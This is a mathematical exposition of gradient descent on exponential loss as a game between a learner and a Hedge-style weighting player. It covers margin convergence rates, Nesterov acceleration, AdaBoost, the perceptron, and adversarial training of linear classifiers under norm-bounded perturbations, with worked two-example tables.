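Let the training examples be (xᵢ, yᵢ), with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. Write v for the model's parameters and zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ for the i-th signed example. The product zᵢ·v is then the signed score of example i, which is positive when v labels the example correctly. (An extra feature fixed at 1 can replace the constant b.) The exponential loss and its gradient are

L(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ·v),

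∇L(v) = −(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ·v) zᵢ.

Divide the second by the first. The factors 1/n cancel, which leaves

−∇L(v)/L(v) = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−zᵢ·v) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ·v).

The example weights p are positive and sum to one, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the signed examples. Examples with lower scores get larger weights. If one example's score is 1 below another's, its weight is e ≈ 2.7 times as large.

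A normalised step divides the gradient by the current loss. Start from v₀ = 0 and fix a round weight α. Round t then has three parts:

1. Compute the example weights pₜ from the current parameters vₜ₋₁.
2. Form the learner's play, wₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i)zᵢ.
3. Set vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + αwₜ.

This is gradient descent with a step size of α/L(vₜ₋₁). After t rounds the parameters are α(w₁ + … + wₜ), so every score is also a sum over past rounds, and the next weights are

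pₜ₊₁(i) ∝ exp(−α(zᵢ·w₁ + … + zᵢ·wₜ)).

This is exactly Hedge's formula with step α. The options are the examples, and the loss of option i in round s is zᵢ·wₛ, the score that the learner's play in that round gives to example i. Running Hedge explicitly would therefore produce the same numbers as gradient descent, up to rounding.

The learner's opponent, not the learner, runs Hedge. It reweights the examples and loses when they score well. The learner only best-responds to the current weights and uses no memory of earlier rounds. The parameters v are a running total of the learner's plays, not a move by either player. They also store everything Hedge needs, because they give the n scores, which determine the weights.

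### The game and its value

To call wₜ a best response, we need to specify a payoff. Wang and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that describes training as a game, use

max over w of min over p of [ pᵀAw − ½‖w‖² ],

where the rows of the matrix A are the signed examples. The term pᵀAw is the average score of w under the weights p. Without the penalty ½‖w‖², the learner could double any positive payoff by doubling w, and there would be no best response. With it, the derivative of the payoff with respect to w is Aᵀp − w, which is zero at

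w = Aᵀp = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ.

So the normalised gradient step matches the best response in length as well as in direction.

Against a best-responding learner, the payoff is ½‖Aᵀp‖². The weighting player therefore looks for weights under which the signed examples cancel as much as possible. Suppose that some linear classifier labels every example correctly, and let γ be the largest margin that any classifier achieves. A vector of length one has an average score of at most ‖Aᵀp‖ under p, and its lowest score cannot exceed its average, so γ ≤ ‖Aᵀp‖ for every p. The minimax theorem implies that the best weights reach equality:

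γ = min over p of ‖Aᵀp‖.

At the equilibrium, the learner's play points in the maximum-margin direction and has length γ, which makes the value of the game γ²/2.

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, describe the same computation in terms of the example weights. Hedge's vector of losses in round t is Awₜ = AAᵀpₜ, which is the gradient of ½‖Aᵀp‖² at pₜ. Gradient descent on the parameters is therefore mirror descent on the example weights. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent to other penalties, and with the entropy penalty its updates are multiplicative. Hedge allows arbitrary losses, but here they are the gradients of one fixed, smooth function. Ji and Telgarsky prove that this function never increases between steps if the examples have length at most 1 and the round weights are at most 1 and do not increase. Under these conditions,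 the example weights cannot cycle endlessly as the two Hedge players did in the coin-tossing game, where the payoffs had no penalty to stop the cycling.

### A run with two examples

Suppose there are two signed examples, z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 0.5), and the round weight is α = 1. The scores of v = (a, b) are a and b/2. The maximum-margin direction makes these scores equal, which requires b = 2a. It is therefore (1, 2)/√5, with margin 1/√5 ≈ 0.447.

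At v = 0, both examples score zero, so their weights are equal. The first play is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.25), which raises the first example's score to 0.5 and the second's to 0.125. The new weights are proportional to exp(−0.5) and exp(−0.125), or (0.41, 0.59) after rescaling. The table shows more steps of the run.

| Round | Example weights p | Learner's play w | Length of w | Parameters v after the round | Margin of v |
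|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.559 | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.224 |
| 2 | (0.41, 0.59) | (0.41, 0.30) | 0.504 | (0.91, 0.55) | 0.258 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.65) | (0.35, 0.33) | 0.476 | (1.25, 0.87) | 0.286 |
| 10 | (0.22, 0.78) | (0.22, 0.39) | 0.448 | (3.03, 3.49) | 0.378 |
| 100 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.447 | (21.11, 39.45) | 0.441 |
| Limit | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.447 | direction (1, 2)/√5 | 0.447 |

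The weights settle at (0.2, 0.8) because the play is then (0.2, 0.4), which adds 0.2 to both scores in every round. The scores keep growing, but their gap approaches ln 4 ≈ 1.39, at which the second weight is four times the first. These are also the equilibrium weights, since ‖Aᵀp‖² = p₁² + ¼(1 − p₁)² is smallest at p₁ = 0.2.

The largest possible margin, γ, always lies between the margin of v and the length of w, so the trainer can use the gap between them to bound the remaining error without knowing γ. After ten rounds, γ is between 0.378 and 0.448. The weights are nearly right by then, but the margin of v takes longer to approach γ because v still includes the early plays, which favoured the first feature.

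After 100 rounds the loss is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, so a round weight of 1 requires an ordinary step size of about 590 million. Ji and Telgarsky acknowledge that people rarely use such large steps in practice. With a constant ordinary step size, the round weights shrink along with the loss, and progress is far slower.

### From low regret to a large margin

A small training loss doesn't imply a large margin, because scaling up the parameters of any classifier that labels every example correctly brings its loss as close to zero as we like. But gradient descent on this objective, which has no margin term, converges to the direction with the largest margin. Researchers call this preference an implicit bias, and the regret of the two players explains it.

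Let C be the sum of both players' regrets, with each round counted by its round weight, divided by the sum of the round weights. Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues assumes that each signed example has length at most 1. If C ≤ γ²/4, the theorem guarantees that

margin of v ≥ γ − 4C/γ².

The proof works with the weighted average of the learner's plays, w̄. This points in the same direction as v, so it has the same margin. Write m(w) for the payoff that w guarantees against the worst weights, which is its lowest score minus ½‖w‖². An argument like the one for mixtures of models, now with a regret term for each player, shows that no fixed vector u guarantees much more than w̄ does:

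m(w̄) ≥ m(u) − C for every u.

Two choices of u complete the proof. First, let u point in the maximum-margin direction and have the same length as w̄. The penalties on the two sides are equal and cancel, so the lowest score of w̄ is at least γ‖w̄‖ − C. Dividing by the length gives

margin ≥ γ − C/‖w̄‖.

This is useful only if w̄ is not too short, so the second step is to bound its length from below. Let u have length γ. Then m(u) = γ² − ½γ² = γ²/2, so the lowest score of w̄ is at least γ²/2 − C, which is at least γ²/4 under the theorem's condition. A vector is at least as long as its inner product with any example of length at most 1, so ‖w̄‖ ≥ γ²/4, and the theorem follows.

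For plain gradient descent, we can tighten the second half. Every play is an average of signed examples, each of which has an inner product of at least γ with the maximum-margin direction. So ‖w̄‖ ≥ γ, and the bound improves to γ − C/γ. With γ = 0.1, the bound on the shortfall from γ becomes 40 times smaller.

### One sequence of moves, two ways to pair them

How small C is depends on how we divide the run into rounds. Gradient descent produces a single alternating sequence,

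p₁, w₁, p₂, w₂, p₃, w₃, …

in which each move responds to earlier ones. We can pair each p with the w that follows it, so that the weighting player moves first, or pair each w with the next p, so that the learner moves first. Wang and colleagues set out both accounts. The numbers in the run are the same, but the regret bounds are very different.

If the weighting player moves first, it runs ordinary FTRL (Hedge), and the learner best-responds to the weights, so the learner's regret is at most zero. Hedge faces losses between −1 and 1, and its worst-case bound gives

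C ≤ (ln n)/(αT) + α/2.

With α = 1, this bound on C never drops below ½. Since γ is at most 1, Theorem 1 requires C to be at most ¼, so the analysis guarantees nothing for the run in the table. Smaller round weights make the bound shrink as T grows. The best fixed α gives C ≤ √(2 ln n / T), and round weights that fall as 1/√t give the rate of order (ln n + ln T)/√T from an earlier analysis by Nacson and colleagues.

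If the learner moves first, the weighting player runs FTRL+. The learner now runs mirror descent, which for the Euclidean norm is online gradient descent. Its step is exactly long enough to land on the best response to the weights of the previous round:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − (wₜ₋₁ − Aᵀpₜ) = Aᵀpₜ,

where pₜ is now the weighting player's answer to wₜ₋₁. So the learner is always one round late. Its best play in round t would have been wₜ₊₁, and the penalty makes the cost of playing wₜ instead exactly ½‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖². Since no example is longer than 1, the play cannot move further than the weights do, and the learner's total regret is at most

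(α/2) Σₜ ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖₁².

The FTRL+ player, for its part, has a regret of at most

ln n − ½ Σₜ ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖₁².

The subtracted term is a refinement of the bound for FTRL+, and it comes from the curvature of the entropy penalty. If α ≤ 1, it covers the whole cost of the learner's lateness. The two regrets add up to at most ln n however long the run lasts, so

C ≤ (ln n)/(αT).

The weights-first account is weak because Hedge's worst-case bound allows for an opponent whose moves change abruptly. This learner's plays change only as fast as the weights do, and the learner-first account uses this.

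Theorem 5 of Wang and colleagues proves a rate of order (ln n)/T by this route, and covers more than gradient descent. It applies to steepest descent, which moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of given length, where a chosen norm measures the length. The norm must satisfy a curvature condition, which the Euclidean norm does. For gradient descent itself, Ji and Telgarsky had already proved, with round weight 1, that

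margin of vₜ ≥ γ − (ln n + 1)/(γt).

In the two-example run this guarantees a margin of 0.409 after 100 rounds, when the true one is 0.441.

Ji and Telgarsky also show that the dependence on ln n is real. For data drawn from a continuous distribution, the gap between the direction of v and the best direction shrinks at order (ln n)/t. They construct a case where the gap is at least (ln n − ln 2)/t once t is large. It has one critical example, (0.1, 0), and n − 1 copies of an easier one, (0.2, 0.2). Hedge starts from equal weights, so the copies together begin with almost all of the weight. By the time Hedge has shifted that weight to the critical example, the copies have pushed v away from the best direction by an amount that grows with ln n.

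Neither player needs low regret on its own. Wang and colleagues also study a pairing for a weighted average of mirror-descent iterates, in which the weighting player uses only the previous round's losses and a penalty. This rule's regret would grow in proportion to T against a worst-case opponent, but the learner here plays FTL+, and its regret is negative enough to cancel the largest term. The margin therefore still converges at a rate of order (ln n)(ln T)/T.

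### Acceleration as optimistic play

Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, a standard way to speed up smooth optimisation, evaluates each gradient a little ahead of the current parameters, in the direction of recent movement. Wang, Hanashiro and colleagues (2022), in *On Accelerated Perceptrons and Beyond*, show that in this game the look-ahead is a form of optimistic play. An optimistic player moves first but includes a guess about the loss to come. The weighting player guesses that the learner will repeat its last play, and chooses

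pₜ(i) ∝ exp(−¼[ Σ over s < t of αₛ zᵢ·wₛ + αₜ zᵢ·wₜ₋₁ ]).

The sum covers the rounds already played, and the last term is the guess. The bracket times its factor of ¼ is the score of example i at a point slightly beyond the current parameters, where Nesterov's method takes its gradient. The learner then moves second and plays FTL+, so wₜ is the weighted average of Aᵀp₁, …, Aᵀpₜ instead of Aᵀpₜ alone.

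The round weights now grow, with αₜ = t. Plain gradient descent could not support this in the argument above, because the cost of the learner's lateness would exceed the FTRL+ player's credit as soon as α rose above 1. In the accelerated version, the learner's play is an average over all rounds and therefore changes slowly, so the guess is good. The weighting player's regret is at most

4 ln n + ⅛ Σₜ t²‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖²,

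where the second term is the price of wrong guesses. The learner's regret is at most

−¼ Σₜ t(t − 1)‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖².

From round 2 onwards, the learner's negative regret covers the price of the guesses. What remains is of order ln n, as before, but the round weights now sum to T(T + 1)/2 instead of T. The result is

margin ≥ γ − (8 ln n + 2)/(γT(T + 1)).

Theorem 6 of the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues extends the (ln n)/T² rate to other norms. It also shows that mirror descent with Nesterov's acceleration and steepest descent with momentum correspond to the same pair of players when their parameters match, although their update rules look quite different.

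The three bounds differ greatly even for a small problem. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the largest possible margin is 0.1. The table shows how many steps are enough to guarantee a margin of 0.09 under each bound.

| Method and argument | Steps that guarantee a margin of 0.09 |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, weights first, best fixed round weight | about 13.8 million |
| Gradient descent, round weight 1, bound of Ji and Telgarsky | about 7,900 |
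| Nesterov's acceleration, round weights 1, 2, 3, … | 239 |

The second row improves on the first mostly because of a better argument, although the round weight also differs, and the third improves on the second because of a different algorithm.

### AdaBoost and the perceptron

Freund and Schapire introduced Hedge in 1997 in the same paper as AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm that already had most of this structure. In each round of AdaBoost, a training routine returns a weak classifier h that does better than chance on the weighted examples. The algorithm adds αh to a running vote, multiplies each example's weight by exp(−αyᵢh(xᵢ)), and rescales the weights. So each example's weight is again proportional to exp(−its signed score), with the vote in place of v. As Ji and Telgarsky recount, Kivinen and Warmuth observed in 1999 that each update projects the old weights, using relative entropy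 as the distance, onto the set of weights under which the latest weak classifier does no better than chance.

AdaBoost differs from gradient descent in how the learner updates v. If each feature is the output of one weak classifier, AdaBoost changes a single coordinate per round, whereas gradient descent changes them all. AdaBoost's update is steepest descent for the ℓ1 norm, which lacks the curvature that Theorem 5 requires. The function that the weights minimise is no longer smooth, because it contains the largest coordinate of Aᵀp instead of its Euclidean length. Ji and Telgarsky note that earlier work applying the mirror-descent view to boosting therefore reached only a rate of about 1/√t. AdaBoost itself does not always reach the largest ℓ1 margin unless it takes smaller steps, as Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire showed with counterexamples in 2004.

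Rosenblatt's perceptron, published in 1958, is an older, related algorithm that looks for an example v misclassifies and adds the signed example to v. If it always picks the example with the lowest score, it plays the game above with FTL in place of Hedge, because an example's score is its total loss. With z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 0.5), a perceptron that kept updating after both labels were right, and chose z₁ in a tie, would use z₁ once and z₂ four times in every five updates. The average weights are again (0.2, 0.8), but the current weights keep jumping between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

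Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron stops after at most 1/γ² updates if no example is longer than 1. Each update adds at least γ to the inner product of the weight vector v with the maximum-margin direction, and at most 1 to ‖v‖². So after M updates, γM ≤ ‖v‖ ≤ √M, which gives M ≤ 1/γ². Ji and Telgarsky's bound gives no better guarantee for gradient descent with round weight 1, since it becomes positive only after (ln n + 1)/γ² steps.

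Three later methods reduced the number of steps to order √(ln n)/γ, although each step processes the whole training set. Soheili and Peña published a smoothed perceptron in 2012, Yu and colleagues published a version based on a method for min-max problems in 2014, and Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky added momentum to normalised gradient descent in 2021. Their original analyses had little in common, but Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that all three methods consist of two optimistic players in a game between a classifier and a distribution over examples. The 2012 and 2021 methods make the same moves. In both, the learner plays first and guesses that the example weights will stay the same. The 2012 method outputs the weighted average of the learner's plays, and the 2021 method outputs their weighted sum, which has the same direction.

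The comparison also exposed a flaw in the 2021 method. With its published step size, the output multiplied each play by the next round's weight. Wang and colleagues corrected the step size so that each play was multiplied by its own round's weight, which improved the guaranteed bound on the margin's shortfall from order (ln t)/t² to order 1/t².

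## Adding the attacker: the exact equivalence for linear models

Wang and colleagues (2023) turn the game between a linear classifier and a distribution over examples into a model of adversarial training by adding n players, each of which chooses the perturbation of one training example. They prove that the resulting n + 2 players, running simple online algorithms, produce exactly the same parameters as adversarial training with normalised gradient steps. One of the players still runs multiplicative weights over the examples, and the formula for its weights does not involve the attack.

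### The game with n + 2 players

The budget ε now caps the s-norm of each perturbation, ‖δ‖ₛ = (Σⱼ |δⱼ|ˢ)^(1/s). With s = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length, and as s grows without limit it becomes the max norm. Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ for the signed examples, as before, and qᵢ = yᵢδᵢ for the signed perturbations, which have the same length as the δᵢ. The game is

max over w of min over p and all qᵢ of [ Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ·w + (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ·w − ½‖w‖² ].

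The first and last terms are those of the two-player game. The middle term comes from the perturbation players and weights them all equally. Weighting each perturbation by the share pᵢ of its example would make the payoff multiply three players' choices together, and no player's losses would be as simple as in the two-player game.

Equal weighting does no harm here because the worst perturbation costs every example the same amount. By Hölder's inequality, the lowest value of q·w within the budget is −ε‖w‖ᵣ, where r is the dual exponent, defined by 1/r + 1/s = 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values, which gives the ε‖w‖₁ of FGSM. The shares pᵢ sum to one and so do n shares of 1/n, so the total cost is ε‖w‖ᵣ either way. The payoff that w guarantees is therefore

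m(w) = minᵢ zᵢ·w − ε‖w‖ᵣ − ½‖w‖².

Dropping the penalty from this quantity and dividing by the Euclidean length of w gives the robust margin. We write ρ for the largest robust margin that any classifier achieves. The best w points in the direction that achieves ρ and has length ρ, just as the best play in the clean game had length γ.

### One round of play

The learner moves first and the others respond. Let pₜ and qₜ be the others' moves after the previous round, and let vₜ₋₁ be the weighted sum of the learner's moves so far.

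1. The learner takes an online gradient step from wₜ₋₁. As in the clean game, the step lands on the best response to the others' previous moves, which is now wₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i)zᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ qₜ(i).
2. The parameters become vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + αwₜ.
3. The weighting player uses FTRL+ with the entropy penalty, so its new weights are proportional to exp(−zᵢ·vₜ).
4. Each perturbation player uses FTL+, and picks the q that would have done the most damage in total over all rounds up to and including this one.

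The last step looks different from an ordinary attack, which considers only the current model. But the damage is linear in the learner's play, so the total over past rounds is

αq·w₁ + αq·w₂ + … + αq·wₜ = q·vₜ.

The best perturbation against the whole history is therefore the best perturbation against the current parameters. The player choosing it can compute it from vₜ alone, without remembering past plays, and it is the exact attack that a trainer would compute.

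The perturbation players also all minimise q·vₜ over the same ball, so they can choose the same q. For a Euclidean budget, q = −εvₜ/‖vₜ‖₂. For a max-norm budget, q = −ε sign(vₜ), applied coordinate by coordinate. If several perturbations tie, the players agree on one.

### Why the attack cancels in the weights

A trainer who runs adversarial training never sees these players. The trainer perturbs the data and computes a gradient on the result. Since the attack lowers every score by ε‖v‖ᵣ, the exponential loss on the perturbed data is

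L_adv(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ·v + ε‖v‖ᵣ) = exp(ε‖v‖ᵣ) · L(v).

The attack multiplies every term by the same factor. When the trainer divides each term by their sum to get the example weights, the factor appears above and below the line and cancels:

pᵢ = exp(−zᵢ·v + ε‖v‖ᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ·v + ε‖v‖ᵣ) = exp(−zᵢ·v) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ·v).

So at any v, the example weights are the same with and without the attack. Suppose two examples have scores of 0.5 and 0.125, and the attack lowers both by 0.056. The exponentials rise from 0.607 and 0.882 to 0.641 and 0.933, but the shares stay at 41% and 59%.

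The attack does change the step. Dividing the gradient on the perturbed data by the loss on the perturbed data gives

−∇L_adv(v)/L_adv(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ + q) = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + q,

because the weights sum to one and q is the same for every example. This is the learner's play wₜ, so a step of size α/L_adv(v) moves the parameters from vₜ₋₁ to vₜ exactly as the game does. (The statement of the theorem in the paper gives the play as ∇L/L, without the minus sign, but the proof has it.)

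Taking logarithms gives ln L_adv(v) = ln L(v) + ε‖v‖ᵣ, so normalised adversarial training is gradient descent on the log clean loss plus the norm penalty ε‖v‖ᵣ. The extra term comes from this penalty, whose downhill direction is q. With a Euclidean budget, each step shortens v by αε along its current direction and is otherwise the same as a clean training step.

The cancellation also lets the weighting player use clean scores throughout the game. The attack affects this player only through v, which the shrinkage has altered.

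### The two-example run under attack

We add a Euclidean attacker with a budget of 0.1 to the earlier data, z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 0.5), with round weight α = 1. At v = 0 no perturbation does any damage, so training starts with a step on clean data and round 1 is the same as before.

After that step, v is (0.5, 0.25), with length 0.559. The weights for round 2 are (0.41, 0.59), and the clean part of the step is (0.41, 0.30). The attack subtracts (0.09, 0.04), the vector of length 0.1 in the direction of v, so the play is (0.32, 0.25).

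| Round | Example weights p | Learner's play w | Length of w | Parameters v after the round | Margin of v | Robust margin of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.559 | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.224 | 0.124 |
| 2 | (0.41, 0.59) | (0.32, 0.25) | 0.405 | (0.82, 0.50) | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| 3 | (0.36, 0.64) | (0.28, 0.27) | 0.384 | (1.09, 0.77) | 0.287 | 0.187 |
| 10 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.18, 0.30) | 0.352 | (2.54, 2.82) | 0.371 | 0.271 |
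| 100 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.16, 0.31) | 0.347 | (16.7, 30.7) | 0.439 | 0.339 |
| Limit | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.155, 0.311) | 0.347 | direction (1, 2)/√5 | 0.447 | 0.347 |

The weights in round 2 match those of the clean run because v is still the same in both runs. From round 3 they differ slightly because the shrinkage has changed v, but they settle at the same values, (0.2, 0.8), and v approaches the same direction. The length of the play at the limit is 0.347 instead of 0.447, shorter by exactly the budget.

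With a Euclidean budget, this happens on any data set that remains separable under the attack, because the robust margin of v is its ordinary margin minus ε, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which direction has the largest margin. The attacked run approaches that direction a little more slowly. After 100 rounds its margin is 0.439, compared with 0.441 without an attack, because v grows by about 0.35 per round instead of 0.45, so the early plays affect its direction for longer.

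### Other norms change the destination

For any other norm the robust margin is

minᵢ zᵢ·v/‖v‖₂ − ε‖v‖ᵣ/‖v‖₂,

and the second term depends on the direction of v. A max-norm attack, for example, costs more when v spreads its weight over many features than when it relies on a few.

In the two-example data set, a max-norm attack with budget 0.1 leaves the best direction at (1, 2), because the two scores tie only along that direction. It changes only the limiting weights, to (0.24, 0.76). The direction does change in a simpler data set with one positive example at (0.8, 0.3) and its mirror image with the opposite label. Both give the same signed example, (0.8, 0.3), and clean training adds a multiple of this vector at every step. A max-norm attack with budget 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each coordinate, so after the first step adversarial training adds multiples of (0.7, 0.2), and the direction of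 v tilts towards the first feature.

At ε = 0.3 the attacker can cancel the second feature entirely. The direction (1, 0) then has a robust margin of 0.5, while the direction that clean training prefers has 0.468. The equilibrium classifier of Balcan and colleagues ignored its non-robust features for the same reason. A Euclidean attack would subtract a multiple of (0.8, 0.3), which would not change its direction.

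Before the game analysis, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) had proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training with ordinary gradient steps converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. They describe this classifier as a compromise between two norms, because it has the largest Euclidean margin that remains after the worst s-norm attack. As the attack budget ε rises towards the largest that any linear classifier can withstand, it becomes the classifier with the largest margin in the attacker's norm. The kind of robustness that training produces therefore depends on the trainer's choice of both budget and norm.

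### The three theorems

Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Mathematical Programming* in 2025, prove one general theorem about the game and two about training methods. The results for training rest on these conditions:

- The model is a linear classifier for two labels, and no training example has Euclidean length above 1.
- The loss is exponential, and every step uses the whole training set.
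- The attacker finds the exact worst perturbation of every example.
- Some classifier labels every example correctly under every allowed perturbation, so ρ is positive.
- The trainer divides each step by the current loss on the perturbed data.

The theorems also apply only when the budget is small enough. The clean maximum-margin classifier first fails at the budget B = γ/‖u‖ᵣ, where γ is the clean margin and u is the classifier's direction, scaled to Euclidean length one. If ε is below B, ρ is positive, because at least this classifier still classifies every attacked example correctly. In the two-example data, B is 0.447 for a Euclidean attack and 1/3 for a max-norm attack.

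**Theorem 7** turns low regret into a robust margin. It requires ε < B. Let C be the learner's regret, plus the weighting player's regret, plus the average regret of the perturbation players, all divided by the sum of the round weights. Let w̄ be the weighted average of the learner's plays. Then

robust margin of v ≥ ρ − C/‖w̄‖.

The proof is the same as for the clean game, except that m(w) now includes the attack. As in the clean game, a second argument bounds the length of w̄ from below, and once C ≤ ρ²/4 the shortfall is at most 4C/ρ². The theorem also bounds the distance between the direction of v and the best direction by a multiple of √C.

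**Theorem 8** covers adversarial training by normalised gradient descent, for norms with 1 < s ≤ 2 and budgets below B/2. It states the equivalence of the training loop and the game, and then sets the round weight to ½ and bounds the regrets. With d features, the shortfall from ρ after T steps is of order K/(γT), where

K = ln n + (1 + ε)² + ε²(d^(1/s − 1/2) + ε)² / ((s − 1)²γ²).

For fixed data and budget, this is the rate (log n)/T. The number of features no longer appears when s = 2. As s approaches 1, the last term grows without limit.

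Each clean step has an inner product of at least γ with the direction u, and the attack can reduce this by at most ε‖u‖ᵣ, which is less than γ/2 under the stricter budget. So every play moves v at least γ/2 in that direction, and the length of v grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

**Theorem 9** adds Nesterov's acceleration and requires ε ≤ B/3. The round weights are now t/2. In each round, the trainer computes both the attack and the gradient at the look-ahead point vₜ₋₁ + (t/2)wₜ₋₁. The learner and the weighting player move as in the accelerated clean game. Like the weighting player, the perturbation players guess that the learner will repeat its last play. For 1 < s ≤ 2, the shortfall is of order K/(γT²), so the rate is (log n)/T². For larger finite s, the rate is (log n)/T, plus a term that depends on the budget and the number of features.

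### The regret of the perturbation players

The hard part of Theorem 8 is the regret bound. In the clean game, the learner was one round late and paid for each change in its best response, and the weighting player's FTRL+ bound contained a credit that covered the cost. Under attack, the best response changes for two reasons, because the weights move and because the shared perturbation q moves. Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the learner's regret is at most

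α Σₜ ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖₁² + α Σₜ ‖qₜ₊₁ − qₜ‖₂².

The weighting player's credit, ½ Σₜ ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖₁², is large enough to offset the first sum if α is at most ½. This is why the theorem uses half the round weight that worked on clean data.

The second sum still has no negative term to offset it. If the perturbation players used FTRL+ with a curved penalty, their regret bound would supply one, but the penalty would keep them from choosing the worst perturbation, and the game would no longer match adversarial training. The exact attack is FTL+, and the standard bound for FTL+ guarantees only that its regret is not positive. A Euclidean perturbation could move from one side of the ball to the other in every round, a distance of 2ε. Under that pessimistic estimate, the bound on the average regret never falls below a constant, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee.

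Wang and colleagues keep FTL+ and show that the swings must die out. For a Euclidean budget the reason is geometric. The perturbation always points directly against v, so it moves only when v turns, and a short step cannot turn a long vector very far:

‖qₜ₊₁ − qₜ‖ ≤ 2εα‖wₜ‖ / (‖vₜ‖ + ‖vₜ₋₁‖).

The plays have bounded length while v grows in proportion to t, so this distance is of order 1/t. The squared distances are then of order 1/t², so their sum over all rounds is finite. In the two-example run, the perturbation moves by about 0.009 between rounds 2 and 3 and by 0.002 between rounds 10 and 11, whereas the pessimistic estimate allows 0.2 each time.

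For other values of s up to 2, the proof uses the strong convexity of the s-norm ball. The ball's surface curves enough that a small turn in v moves the worst point only slightly. The curvature is (s − 1)/ε, and the factor (s − 1)² in K comes from it. At s = 1 the ball has flat faces and sharp corners, so the attacker puts the whole budget on the largest coordinate of v and can switch abruptly when another coordinate overtakes it.

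The max norm has a similar problem, since its perturbation of a coordinate flips from −ε to +ε as soon as that coordinate of v changes sign. Adversarial training with a max-norm budget often leads to this situation, because the best robust direction can give some features no weight. In such a coordinate, the attack penalises movement either way, as the expansion of the robust margin in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows. For the signed example (0.8, 0.3), a budget of 0.4 would make the second coordinate of v hover around zero, and the perturbation would keep flipping. The proof therefore fails for this norm, but training would still succeed in this example. The first coordinate grows by 0.4α per round while the second stays bounded, so the direction converges to (1, 0) at a rate of 1/T.

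Acceleration makes the problem less severe. The perturbation players now incur regret when they guess wrong, and the learner's negative regret offsets the part of it that depends on how far the learner's play moved. The sum of the squared swings still remains. For s ≤ 2 that sum is bounded. For larger s it can grow in proportion to T, but the round weights sum to about T²/4, so the average still falls as 1/T. Theorem 9 states this for finite s. That restriction looks inessential, because the argument needs only a limit on how far a perturbation can move, and the max norm also gives such a limit, 2ε√d in Euclidean length.

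### Earlier rates and the effect of the step size

Two earlier analyses of the same training loop used a constant ordinary step size. One found much slower convergence to the best direction, and the other gave no rate for it. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) analysed logistic regression under a Euclidean attack with a budget below γ. They proved that the loss on perturbed data falls at a rate of order (ln t)²/t, and that the classifier reaches a margin of at least ε after a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). They did not prove a rate at which the margin approaches γ.

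They motivate the result with an adversarial perceptron, which shows the role of the shrinkage. Each update takes an example whose robust score is not positive, adds the signed example to v, and subtracts ε times the direction of v. This adds at least γ − ε to the inner product with the maximum-margin direction and at most (1 + ε)² to ‖v‖². By Novikoff's argument, the procedure stops after at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² updates, with a margin of at least ε. For the two-example data and a budget of 0.1, the bound is 10 updates, compared with 5 for the ordinary perceptron.

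For the exponential loss and a general s-norm attack, Li and colleagues proved that 1 minus the cosine of the angle between v and the best robust direction falls as (log n)/(log T). Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps. Halving a bound of order 1/T takes only twice as many steps, and halving one of order 1/T² takes about 41% more.

Most of the difference comes from the step size. As on clean data, a constant ordinary step size makes the round weights shrink in proportion to the loss. If the loss falls roughly as 1/t, the round weights sum to about ln T, and dividing a total regret of order ln n by ln T gives the form of the older rate. The normalised step keeps the round weights constant, so their sum grows in proportion to T, and the game analysis shows that the regret does not grow to offset this.

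The same calculation explains why both earlier papers found that adversarial training with constant steps reaches a large margin faster than clean training. Charles and colleagues constructed a case, with a single example and a starting point at right angles to it, in which clean gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to reach a margin of ε. Li and colleagues proved that with a Euclidean budget very close to γ, and closer for longer runs, the direction error falls as 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for clean training.

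A Euclidean attack doesn't change the direction that v converges to, so it can only help by speeding up training. The factor exp(ε‖v‖) multiplies the gradient as well as the loss, so with a constant step size the updates shrink more slowly. The length of v grows roughly as (ln t)/(γ − ε) instead of (ln t)/γ. In their experiment with four training points, Li and colleagues set ε to 0.95γ, which makes the first expression 20 times the second. The attacked run reduced even the clean loss much faster. Normalising the step cancels exp(ε‖v‖), which is why the attacked run in the table has no such advantage. For Euclidean attacks on linear models, the reported speed-up therefore comes mainly from the step size, and a trainer can get it on clean data by normalising the step.

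The rates for normalised adversarial training match those for clean data in their dependence on T.

| Analysis | Step size | Attack norm | Guarantee after T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | constant | s = 2 | margin of at least ε once T is polynomially large |
| Li and colleagues | constant, budget tuned to T | s = 2 | direction error of order 1/√T, up to logarithms |
| Li and colleagues | constant | any s ≥ 1 | direction error of order (log n)/(log T) |
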